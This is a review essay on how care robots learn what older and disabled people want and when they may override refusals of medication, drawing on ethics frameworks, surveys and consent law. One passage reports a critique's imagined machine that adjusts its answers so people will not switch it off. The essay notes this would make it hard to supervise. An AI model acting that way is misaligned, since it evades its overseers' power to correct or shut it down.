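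Freedman and colleagues call this error *choice set misspecification*. In their example, a shopper buys the more expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. They simulated robots that learned what people want from routes across a grid, with randomly drawn choice sets. The error typically caused no loss. It was most harmful when the robot assumed the person had better options than she did and also overlooked the worse ones she had turned down, as in the second row of the table. The average loss was then 2.1 and the largest 24.7, while in the two kinds of error most similar to this one, no loss exceeded 1.7.

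*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proposes that robots assume a person has fewer options. It proves that, if the person always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates what they can do may become certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. The proposed method compares each demonstration only with clumsier or simpler versions of itself, which the person could presumably have managed.

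Freedman and colleagues instead advise designers to err towards a large choice set. In their simulations, extra options helped slightly on average when the person could already do the best thing, and a large set is less likely to miss the poor options she rejected. In the cup example, though, the best option is out of the man's reach, and the robot learns the wrong thing if its choice set includes options he never had. For care robots, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice looks safer, because a robot that has learned nothing still has a reason to ask what the person wants.

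There is little evidence from people. Ten students with an average age of 22 used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that were deliberately hard to demonstrate. In one, a cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The robot that assumed the students could make fewer movements came closer to the intended objective than one that assumed they could make any movement, and the students rated it higher. However, they used the awkward joystick for only a few minutes, which is very different from living with the effects of a stroke.

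### Instructions and what people think the robot can do

If the man can tell the robot that he wants the cup at his mouth, his arm no longer matters. But people's instructions depend on what they think the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed the switches up. If the reward can score only which switch the robot presses, any reward that looks right to the supervisor leads to the unsafe state. They use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function satisfies a person's expectations both in the task as the person understands it and in reality. In this case, rewarding the safe outcome itself would avoid the problem, which is a reason to let people say what they want to happen as well as what the robot should do.

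People also leave out of their instructions whatever they think can't happen. A woman might tell her robot to fetch her glasses by the shortest route and say nothing about the bedroom where her husband is asleep, because she assumes the robot can't open the door.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method uses an instruction to infer what else the person may want. Based on what she believes about the robot, it lists the places that no best plan would visit, since she may want the robot to stay out of them, and the places that every best plan would visit, since she may need it to go there. The robot then looks for a plan it can carry out that avoids the first set of places and visits the second, and asks a question only if it can't find one. If the only way to the glasses led through the bedroom, it would ask whether it had to stay out of that room.

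On five kinds of grid puzzle with simulated people, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A faster method that asked no questions violated about one to six expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan gave their algorithm the person's beliefs about the robot from the start. In a home, the robot would first have to find out that the woman thinks it can't open doors.

### How much control people want

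How much control a person wants over a robot is itself a preference, and it varies with the task. For *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), Yang, Patel and colleagues surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about four versions of the same household robot. One acted on its own, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one had a remote professional operator, and one did only what the user steered it to do. Participants rated how much in control they would feel, from 1 to 5. The ratings estimated with the researchers' statistical model were 3.4 for the robot the user steered, 2.5 for the one the user taught, 1.5 for the autonomous one and 1.4 for the one with a remote operator.

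Participants mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they could teach for watering plants and fetching the mail. They most often ranked the robot they steered themselves first for feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother. They overwhelmingly ranked it first for making a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching their own prescribed medicine after surgery, and ranked the autonomous robot last for both.

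Medicine is one of the first jobs makers give to care robots, but these participants wanted to control it themselves. They were young, mostly women, and imagining robots they had never used. Yang and colleagues say researchers still need to ask people with physical disabilities, for whom steering a robot through every movement may be exhausting. The teachable robot result is encouraging because it suggests people can hand over the work and still feel partly in control if the robot learned from them.

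### When dementia changes what someone wants

Most methods for learning preferences assume that preferences don't change. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) explains why this assumption fails for people with dementia. Many become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day, and their lucidity comes and goes. Over months or years, the illness changes what a person can do and enjoy.

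A robot that never discounts old evidence adapts slowly. If the woman with the spoon ranked gentleness first on 100 days and then changed her mind, the estimate would take another 100 days to return to 50 percent. If the robot reduced the weight of its earlier evidence by 10 percent at each new ranking, its estimate would favor her new preference after seven rankings. But it would also drop a lifelong preference after one bad week. The discount rate determines how far a person's present wishes outweigh her earlier ones.

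A new robot starts with no information about the person, and many learning methods work by trial and error, which can distress or overstimulate someone with dementia before the robot has learned anything useful. Relatives and clinicians could teach the robot instead, but both groups are already overburdened, as Kubota and colleagues point out.

Besides the safety risks of a robot misunderstanding a person, Kubota and colleagues discuss three risks that can arise even when it understands the person well. The robot may override the person's choices, its company may replace human company, and it may use what it knows to sell the person things or extract information. A caregiver told the team about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted more than ten popsicles a day. They made her happy but upset her stomach and her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could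 "be the bad guy" and refuse her. A robot that had learned her tastes could do this more smoothly, by offering something else she likes or changing the subject. Kubota and colleagues observe that this protects her health but still restricts her autonomy.

### A spoonful and a dinner with friends

Nearly all the preferences robots learned in these studies were about a task, such as how a spoon should move or how far away a robot should stand, rather than about a person's life, like the singer's wish to sit through his rehearsals. Feeding robots, which researchers have begun to personalise with disabled users, show how much the two kinds of preference can differ.

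Some of this work concerns equipment. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four residents with limited mobility compared a new utensil with an ordinary spoon. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when a person is ready for the next bite, which caregivers judge from head movements, chewing and talking. Its developers trained the system on data from 14 people without motor impairments and tested it with 15 more, then with two people who had motor impairments. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes a more flexible system called FEAST. Users say or type what they want, and a language model changes the robot's routine accordingly. FEAST's developers consulted 21 people with disabilities, and two community researchers then used the system at home for five days.

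Kashyap and colleagues asked six people who need help with eating to design a robot for a restaurant, using software that turned their descriptions into pictures. One participant said that when she goes out with friends, she often has only a drink and takes her food home. Earlier research had found that some disabled people avoid eating out, partly because they have to interrupt the conversation to ask for each bite. The six imagined a robot that is unobtrusive, fits in with the relationships at the table and does more than feed. A robot that learned only the best speed for a spoon would miss that this woman often gives up eating with her friends. The researchers learned this by talking to people before anyone had built the robot.

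Rankings and pushes reveal little about preferences of this kind. The singer needs only a minute to compare three ways of being handed a tablet, but he would have to live through three different weeks to compare them.

A robot can learn a little more from demonstrations. His pill box shows that he takes the tablet around noon on two days a week, and a robot could learn to expect that. It would not know why, so its predictions would be wrong when the choir moved to another day. What people do over months also depends heavily on what they are able to do. A woman who stays indoors all winter may like being at home, or she may be afraid of the stairs, and a robot that assumes she could go out whenever she liked would repeat the mistake with the cup.

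An assistance game could in principle include the choir, because the hidden objective can be anything the designers can represent. But if they list only "tablet now" and "tablet later" as possibilities, the robot will never ask about the singing.

The most direct way for a robot to learn what a person wants is for him to tell it. "Not on choir days, or I'll have to leave the rehearsal" takes him a few seconds to say and gives both the rule and the reason. The robot still needs a way to store that information. The system that Shankar and colleagues built has to turn every comment into a setting for speed, distance or notifications, so it would lose the information about choir. Its language model writes a reason beside each rule, but the decision trees that control the robot don't include those reasons.

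Dementia also takes away speech. Kubota and colleagues note that spoken prompts no longer work in the late stages, when touch, sound and music are more useful. A robot may still be able to tell whether the man enjoys a song, but it would have to rely on what he said earlier, or on someone who remembers, to know what the choir meant to him.

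## When the person refuses: weighing health against choice

A robot that has been told about the choir must still decide how to respond when the singer refuses his eight o'clock tablet. It can accept his answer, remind him later, warn him about the risks or tell his doctor. The options that intervene more may protect his health better, but they leave him less say over his morning.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot to make this choice and described it in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). It is a Nao, a small humanoid that can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. To the Andersons' knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

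### Three duties and a learned rule

The robot has three duties: to make sure the patient benefits from his medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect his autonomy, meaning his freedom to decide for himself. These are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called *prima facie* duties, each of which binds unless another duty outweighs it in the case at hand. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Reminding him too often or reporting him too soon violates his autonomy.

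Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons had a program learn one from examples. They score every action on every duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of the project, gives typical scores. While a delay is still harmless, a reminder scores 0 on avoiding harm, 0 on providing benefit and −1 on respecting autonomy, and saying nothing scores 0, 0 and +2. Once the delay has become dangerous, a reminder scores +2, +2 and −1.

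The program's examples were pairs of actions for which experts in medical ethics agreed on the better one. According to the critique, the experts all agreed on four of 18 possible cases, or on eight if each case's mirror image counts as well. The program then searched for a rule that fits every example. Such a rule has the form

prefer A to B if, for every duty i, (A's score on i) − (B's score on i) ≥ vᵢ

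where the program learns the limits vᵢ. A rule can contain several sets of limits, and A wins if it meets all the limits in any one set.

The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. It does this by reminding the patient again or messaging the overseer, because it cannot force anyone to take a tablet.

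### A diuretic and a dose of insulin

The overseer first enters the time the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes.

Suppose the singer and a woman with diabetes each refuse a dose at eight. The singer's doctor has entered 1 for harm and 1 for benefit, both over 24 hours. The woman is refusing insulin, and her doctor has entered 2 for each, both over four hours. Suppose also that harm and lost benefit build up steadily, and that the robot gives a reminder when the harm score for accepting the refusal reaches −1 and emails the doctor when it reaches −2. All these figures are invented.

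| Time | Singer: harm, benefit | Robot | Woman: harm, benefit | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0, 0 | Accepts | 0, 0 | Accepts |
| 10:00 | −0.1, −0.1 | Accepts | −1, −1 | Reminds her |
| 12:00 | −0.2, −0.2 | Accepts, and he takes the tablet | −2, −2 | Emails her doctor |

The singer rehearses undisturbed, although music is not part of any score. The robot leaves him alone because his doctor considers a short delay harmless, and it would do the same if he refused because he was half asleep. Whether it leaves him alone therefore depends on the doctor's figures. If a cautious doctor had entered one hour instead of 24, the robot would challenge him at nine, before he left the house.

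Once the harm reaches the limit, it no longer matters how strongly or how clearly the person objects. Under an earlier version of the rule, from 2007, a health worker should challenge a decision only if it "isn't fully autonomous", as the critique quotes it, and accepting it would also do harm or mean losing a serious benefit. The robot would therefore accept a clear-headed refusal of insulin. The 2010 version has no autonomy condition, so the robot would challenge the same refusal even though the Andersons assume that the patient is competent.

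### Six actions on a later robot

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on a robot that does more than manage medication. Their paper *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* shows how the robot scores six actions on seven duties when a reminder is due. At that moment, every action scores zero on three of the duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing long immobility). The table shows the other four.

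| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot gives the reminder because its learned rule compares the actions duty by duty, and here it ranks keeping a commitment first. The critique explains the earlier robot's choices by adding scores, but adding up the rows here would leave charging, reminding and looking for a task tied at −1. When the robot detects something new, such as a refusal, an ignored warning or a low battery, it fills in the table again and re-sorts the actions, which it can do about ten times a second.

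The table makes the designers' judgements easy to inspect. In it, for example, notifying the overseer counts as twice as serious a violation of autonomy as warning the patient. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that explicit principles also let a robot justify its actions. They expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many areas, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

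The group tested this by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four fields. The ethicists, none of whom was answering as a patient, gave the system's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88 percent. The test favored the system, since 60 percent of the questions came from cases used to train it and one of the ethicists worked on the project.

In Scientific American, the Andersons write that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree. But the learned rule also gives answers for the medication cases on which their experts had not all agreed.

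### A single duty to promote welfare

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a sufficiently advanced machine should have a single duty rather than several: to "satisfice expected welfare", which means choosing an option that is good enough, even if it is not the best. Its premises are that human beings have only this one overriding duty and that machines have the same duties as human beings.

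HedonMed, the critique's imagined machine, would still give weight to autonomy, because feeling in control is an important part of a happy life, but would treat it as one good among many. On rare occasions, it would overrule a competent patient for the sake of her welfare. This view is attractive because it explains why one duty should outweigh another, whereas the Andersons' rule rests on what experts happened to agree on, and experts can be wrong.

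By the critique's own account, the technology for HedonMed does not exist. Without enough time or information, HedonMed would fall back on rules of thumb and behave much like the Andersons' robot. A robot in someone's home nearly always lacks enough information, so the proposal would change little about how to build one now.

A separate duty to respect autonomy can also protect things that an estimate of welfare misses. If HedonMed has no information about the choir, its estimate of the singer's welfare leaves the choir out, and the calculation may favour pressing him. A robot that gives weight to the refusal itself can protect the choir even without that information. People often refuse because of something the designers didn't think of, so a refusal is one of the few signals a robot gets about what its objective omits.

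Because HedonMed counts everyone's welfare equally, it might let its own patient stay in pain if a stranger needed the drug more. It would also withhold any decision so inhumane that people would switch it off. A machine that adjusts its answers to avoid being switched off would be hard to supervise, though the critique presents this behaviour as a safeguard.

### Autonomy above safety and company

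Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that autonomy should normally take priority when the values in their framework conflict, even over safety and social connectedness. They wrote the framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot as a companion for frail, isolated people living at home. Its six values are autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness.

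Their main argument compares older people with younger adults. Many 45-year-olds are forgetful, or can't move well after an accident, and nobody considers them unfit to run their own lives. Unless an older person is cognitively impaired, she has the same right to make mistakes and live with the results. If she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up, and it should let her turn off its prompts about the frame.

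*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews studies in which some older adults liked proactive features such as exercise reminders but insisted on being able to disable them. Others wanted to be able to switch off the whole system.

A person's choice can also outweigh the value of company. Sorell and Draper value contact with people the user has chosen, and they accept that someone who dislikes everyone available might sensibly prefer to be alone.

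Autonomy does not always take priority in their framework. The robot should not help with a suicide, it should stop an activity if the user collapses, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. They acknowledge that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for intervening, because a cautious enough safety regime would leave an old person with no choices at all.

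For medication, Sorell and Draper suggest a sensor that tells the user, rather than a remote carer, that she has missed a tablet, so she can decide whether to take it. The Andersons' robot would eventually email the doctor. The two approaches might agree about insulin, since Sorell and Draper allow exceptions when someone's life or physical well-being is at stake. They differ over the many refusals that could do some harm but not much. The Andersons' rule supports challenging these refusals, while Sorell and Draper would usually leave the person alone.

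### Reasons to override a refusal

Overriding someone's choice for their own good is called paternalism. One defence of it is that it can protect the person's autonomy. A stroke or a diabetic coma can take away far more choices than a reminder does, so a robot that insists today may leave the person freer next year. This argument is good for insulin but poor for a diuretic taken four hours late. It also depends on predicting what will happen to the particular person, which a robot can't do well if its only information is the drug and the time.

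A robot may also be unable to tell whether a person who refuses has the capacity to decide. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made, and pain, fever or confusion can temporarily remove it. Sorell and Draper make a similar point about a man who asks a robot to drop him from a balcony. They argue that the robot should not obey because, even if he has thought it through, it would not normally be able to verify that.

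But a robot can refuse to drop a man from a balcony by doing nothing, whereas it must act against him to override his refusal of a pill. Doubt about his capacity to decide is a reason to fetch someone who can assess it, but it does not justify overriding his refusal. Sorell and Draper's framework offers little help once capacity is clearly impaired, because they wrote it for people with nearly full cognitive functioning. That leaves out many people with dementia, for whom researchers have designed several of the medication and reminder robots.

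Carers' interests matter too. If the singer ends up in hospital, his daughter may have to travel to him at short notice. One could argue that the more a person depends on others, the less freedom he should have to take risks whose consequences fall on them. Sorell and Draper consider this objection but are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their carers. They put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto, but they set aside cases of high dependence, where the objection is strongest.

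What good human carers do gives paternalism some further support. Physiotherapists coax and sometimes push patients through uncomfortable exercises, and many patients are grateful later. Sorell and Draper suggest that how hard a robot should push may depend on what the person agreed to when it arrived. Someone who asked for a strict exercise coach has less reason to object when it is strict. They would also allow a robot to decline tasks the person could reasonably do herself, which is a milder kind of pressure because the robot only withholds its help.

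### Forced medication by a robot nurse

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), studied what people think of a much harsher response to a refusal. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, because she may be in danger without it. The patient refuses. The nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, has information suggesting the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either medicates her by force or disobeys the doctor and leaves her alone.

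The researchers first read a version in which the robot uses force. Their listeners were 30 people aged 69 to 97 living in nine Finnish care homes. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many residents focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed that they would get used to anything.

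The residents disagreed with each other when asked to imagine a human nurse doing the same. Some thought it would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others pointed out that a patient could ask the nurse for her reasons, and that she could check the order with the doctor.

Four experiments followed. The paper gives a total of 2,150 participants, though the individual samples add up to slightly fewer. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, each from 1 to 7. The last column shows how many points lower the robot scored than the human nurse when each used force.

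| Setting and number analysed | What else varied | Robot's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online, 981 | Nurse competent, or prone to mistakes | 0.58, or 0.68 |
| Library in Helsinki, 267 | Patient alive the next day, or dead from a sudden illness | 0.56, or 0.70 |
| Online, 500 | Order from a human doctor or an AI doctor | 1.44 overall |

Participants generally rated robot and human nurses about equally for respecting a patient's refusal. On the whole, they preferred respecting the refusal to using force, and this preference was more consistent for robots. They rated a human nurse who kept making mistakes 0.35 points higher when she followed the order than when she respected the refusal. When the patient died, they rated the human nurse about the same for either decision.

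The story makes the refusal easier to respect, since the medicine is not strictly necessary. Respecting the patient also means disobeying a doctor. A high score for the robot that held back could therefore mean that people want robots to honour refusals, or that they like a machine that questions a bad order. Laakasuo and colleagues consider both readings.

### Warm, competent or trustworthy

A related experiment, also published in 2023, left out the violence. Its 524 participants, most from Brazil or Portugal, read about Lena, a human or robot nurse visiting a patient with no cognitive problems. The patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either what the patient would gain by taking it or what she would lose by not taking it. Lena then either respects the decision or tells the patient she will have to take the medicine. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to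 7, were as follows.

| Rating of Lena | Respects the refusal | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

The difference in warmth is large. The differences in competence and trust are small, and the difference in trust appeared only when Lena talked about gains. These small differences could still matter commercially. A company that asked customers whether its robot seemed competent and trustworthy would have a reason to make it insist, and a company that asked about warmth would have a reason to make it give way.

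People found the robot Lena about as morally acceptable as the human Lena, whatever she decided. Laakasuo and colleagues had found a clear penalty for robots that used force, so people may object much more to a machine that physically overpowers someone than to one that argues. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differed in country, wording and setting. It fits to some extent with earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, where people's ratings varied with whether a robot repeated its request or used force, and with how ill the patient was.

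### A robot that walks residents to therapy

Interviews can uncover options that an experimenter did not put into the story. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, consulted 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In one of two group discussions, residents saw a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

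Every group agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy, and that her autonomy comes before the good it would do her. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge whether two more sentences might help or whether the resident has made up her mind. She doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. A robot that stopped after a fixed number of reminders would leave out this judgement.

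The caregivers took a different view of residents who want to walk back alone. One said that some residents cannot assess the danger, that accidents happen, and that staff may be unable to find the person afterwards. In that situation, the caregiver said, "safety comes first". Searching for a missing resident also takes staff away from everyone else. The residents had ordinary reasons for wanting to go alone. One didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it.

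Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should negotiate, then accept the resident's decision and notify the staff, who can step in if necessary. Therapists also wanted to be told about refusals. This resembles the last step of the Andersons' robot, except that the robot notifies staff even when the risk is low. The proposal respects the resident's decision in the moment, but if every refusal brings a caregiver, refusing soon becomes more trouble than going to therapy. Zhong and Schmiedel recognise a similar danger with health information. They warn that residents may feel watched through the robot, and suggest that it ask for consent before sharing how they feel.

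Draper and Sorell held focus groups on their own framework with older people and carers in several countries. According to Zhong and Schmiedel, the participants similarly confirmed that autonomy should come first, except where safety was at risk. This supports the framework less than it seems to, because conflicts with safety are the hard case, and even then the framework puts autonomy first unless the harm is serious.

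### What a written story can tell a designer

These studies can show what people will not tolerate. A maker considering a robot that could restrain patients would learn from the Finnish interviews that residents find the idea frightening. The studies also show which details people care about, such as whether they can ask for a reason, and where groups with different jobs will disagree. The Swiss caregivers worried about missing residents, a practical problem that a designer could easily overlook.

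The stories are much less useful for deciding how many reminders a robot should give, or when it should call a doctor. Readers learn from a story that the patient is competent, or that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. A robot at the singer's bedside would have to work these things out, and many of its mistakes would come from getting them wrong. The stories also describe one dramatic refusal, whereas the singer faces the same mild pressure twice a week for years. Nobody can tell from a few minutes' reading whether he would get used to it, give in or put the robot away.

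Study participants are often not the people who would live with the robot. Participants in the two online experiments averaged 42 and 29 years old, and only 11.5 percent of those who read about Lena had ever needed care at home. The Finnish and Swiss studies interviewed residents, but the Swiss study included only five, all from one home.

Even a perfect survey of older people could not answer the moral question. If 80 percent approved of a message to the doctor after two refusals, the other 20 percent would still have a claim to refuse in private, and Sorell and Draper's argument for that claim does not depend on how many people share it. A survey could help a maker choose the robot's initial setting. Whether each person can change that setting is a separate decision, which the singer has a better claim to make than the average respondent.

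## Consent, and whose goals the robot serves

As long as the singer's refusal is one score among several, a large enough health score can outweigh it. Consent works differently. It is permission that he gives for a stated purpose and can withdraw, and while he withholds it, the robot must leave the action alone, however much good the action might do. The robot still pursues its health measure, but only through actions he currently permits:

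choose the action a with the highest H(a), where a must belong to P(t)

H(a) is the health score the robot expects from an action, and P(t) is the set of actions the person permits at time t.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, warn robot designers against equating consent with user preferences. People generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front, but most would accept a shove from behind that saved them from a car. A person can also consent to an injection he dislikes or refuse a third glass of wine he would enjoy.

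### A refused reminder

Suppose the singer has told his robot that on choir days it must not remind him before noon or message his daughter about tablets. At eight he refuses the tablet. A dose taken now scores 1, a dose at noon 0.8 and a missed dose 0. Another reminder now has a 0.3 chance of working, or 0.5 if it mentions his daughter, and a phone call from her has a 0.8 chance. If he still hasn't taken the tablet by noon, the chance that he takes it then is 0.9 with a reminder and 0.5 without one. These figures are invented.

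| Option | Health score | Permitted on a choir day |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing more | 0.40 | Yes |
| Remind him at noon | 0.72 | Yes |
| Remind him now and at noon | 0.80 | No |
| The same, but mention his daughter now | 0.86 | No |
| Ask his daughter to ring now, and remind him at noon | 0.94 | No |

The man's rules make the robot wait until noon, when it would otherwise have his daughter phone him at breakfast. Doubling the value of a dose doubles every score in the table, so the robot's choice stays the same. If a penalty were used instead of the rules, it would have to double too to keep preventing the phone call. On other mornings, he can still allow the robot one plain repeat of the reminder.

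The rules only stop the robot from doing things he has refused. If a noon reminder works better when it makes him feel guilty, the robot will word it that way unless he has ruled that out.

Consent rules have to cover actions that nobody has discussed with the man the robot cares for. For example, a software update might let the robot phone the conductor of his choir. If the robot may do anything he hasn't refused, it could make that call before he knew it was able to. Under a stricter rule, which allows only what he has agreed to, someone would first have to explain the new action to him and get his agreement. This makes the robot less useful in its first weeks, but it suits a machine that composes its own sentences, since nobody could list in advance everything it might say.

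Withdrawing consent is harder when a robot is moving someone. If a woman says stop while a lift holds her above her bed, doing nothing leaves her hanging there. The robot's permitted actions need to include a safe way to end each one, which in her case means lowering her slowly back onto the mattress.

*PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot that limits the force it applies to each part of a person's body, based on comfort. If the arm can't keep within every limit at once, the robot uses a ranking of body parts to decide which limit comes first. Its developers asked 98 people how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body, and later tested bed bathing with eight people who had no visible mobility limitations. Because the limits concern comfort, a robot could stay within all of them while bathing someone who had said no to a bath.

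### What a person agrees to, and ElliQ's rules

People can agree to several different things when they accept a care robot, and agreeing to one of them does not settle the others.

| Permission | What the singer might say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To have the robot | "It can stay in the kitchen" | Everything it does there |
| To a goal | "Help me keep up with my tablets" | How, and at what time |
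| To an action | "Remind me at noon" | Who hears about it |
| To sharing data | "Tell my doctor if I miss three days in a row" | Other people and other information |

People who agree to have a robot at home may not want to use it every day. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a week-long trial in which researchers placed a robot that leads cognitive stimulation therapy in the homes of nine people with dementia, all of whom had enough capacity to consent, and asked them to use it daily. One person completed eight sessions, two completed one each, and a man of 98 completed none. Illness or technical trouble may explain some of this, but a robot that treated consent to its presence as consent to daily sessions would have had grounds to press most of the group to take part.

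ElliQ, the tabletop companion, has separate rules for some of these permissions. Berlinger and colleagues describe them in an August 2026 preprint from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. When a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. But if the user connects ElliQ to health professionals, the professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders.

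The singer's daughter could therefore not make ElliQ press him about tablets at eight, but his doctor could. He accepts this when he connects the doctor, and the rule as described gives him no separate say over the goals the doctor then sets. There is a good reason for the exception, since it would be dangerous to let patients change their prescriptions by talking to a robot. But the doctor can set the dose without also deciding how often the robot mentions it, so the singer could be allowed to refuse the reminders without changing his prescription.

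Under the company's code of ethics, ElliQ shares data only with "explicit and specific permission from the user". During development, the team discussed whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on what it records, and decided that control should stay with the user. ElliQ will not access or manage financial data, even if the user asks it to.

These are the company's commitments. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, studied its documents rather than ElliQ's behaviour in people's homes. The code also allows exceptions, since the user's wishes govern ElliQ's unprompted suggestions only "when possible".

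### Doubtful or changing capacity

A woman with dementia may be unable to understand what happens to a camera's recordings but still able to say that she doesn't want a bath. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows for this. RDaSH's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 policy*, written for the staff of a National Health Service trust, lists the Act's five principles. Staff must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and an unwise decision does not prove incapacity. If she does lack capacity, they must act in her best interests, after considering whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose as well. NICE, which advises the health service on good practice, calls for capacity to be assessed for a specific decision at a specific time.

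Robot researchers have sometimes used a cruder test of capacity than the Act's. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) propose seven scenarios for testing how care robots handle conflicts of values. For missed medication, they suggest that a robot might always put well-being before autonomy if the patient can't make decisions, and give dementia as an example. Under the Act, a diagnosis of dementia would not be enough to show that a patient can't make decisions.

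A robot can't carry out a capacity assessment, but it can take some of the practicable steps to help a person decide. Mersey Care's *Common obstacles challenges and barriers* notes that a person with dementia may decide better in the morning, so the robot could ask her about next week's routine after breakfast, one question at a time.

In 2026 the UK Supreme Court also separated agreement from capacity when it overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026) explains that a person who lacks the capacity to decide on her residence and care can now give valid consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of her liberty. 4PB's *UK Supreme Court on Deprivation Of Liberty* (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that someone without legal capacity may still understand the arrangements and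 agree to them. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty and valid consent*.

The case concerned confinement, but a robot maker faces the same difficulty. If a confused woman's smile counts as consent to a camera in her bedroom, nobody has to justify putting it there. But her reactions still need to count for something, or nobody has to notice when she turns away from the camera.

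A robot could apply different rules to refusal and consent. If a person refuses an action that isn't urgent, the robot would stop, whatever her capacity to decide, because leaving her alone for an hour seldom does much harm. If she agrees, the robot would need more evidence that she is able to consent the more harm the action could do. Her agreement would be enough for playing a song, but using a camera would require a proper assessment of her capacity. The rule for refusals fails when someone refuses every wash for weeks, and the decision then belongs to people who can assess her, not to the robot.

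### Relatives who decide for someone else

Health workers often turn to the family for consent when a patient can't give it. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 298 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile who had worked in health care or had ties to it. Participants watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or support walking. Their average ratings of how ethical the robots were ranged from 5.8 to 6.5 out of 7. In optional written answers, participants said that acceptable use depends on informed consent and on people's freedom to decide whether to use a robot, and they worried especially about consent from psychiatric patients. One participant fully recommended the robots as long as the patient consented, or a family member did so if the patient had dementia.

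The participants came from a paid online panel and answered as professionals, so the study doesn't show what patients think. The written answers show which worries came to mind, but not how common each worry is among care workers.

A family member's consent is an imperfect substitute for the person's own because relatives often misjudge what the person wants. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports on a review of 16 studies that compared 2,595 patients' choices in imagined medical situations with their stand-ins' predictions. The stand-ins were right 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Their accuracy was 79 percent when the situation involved the patient's current health and 58 percent when it involved dementia.

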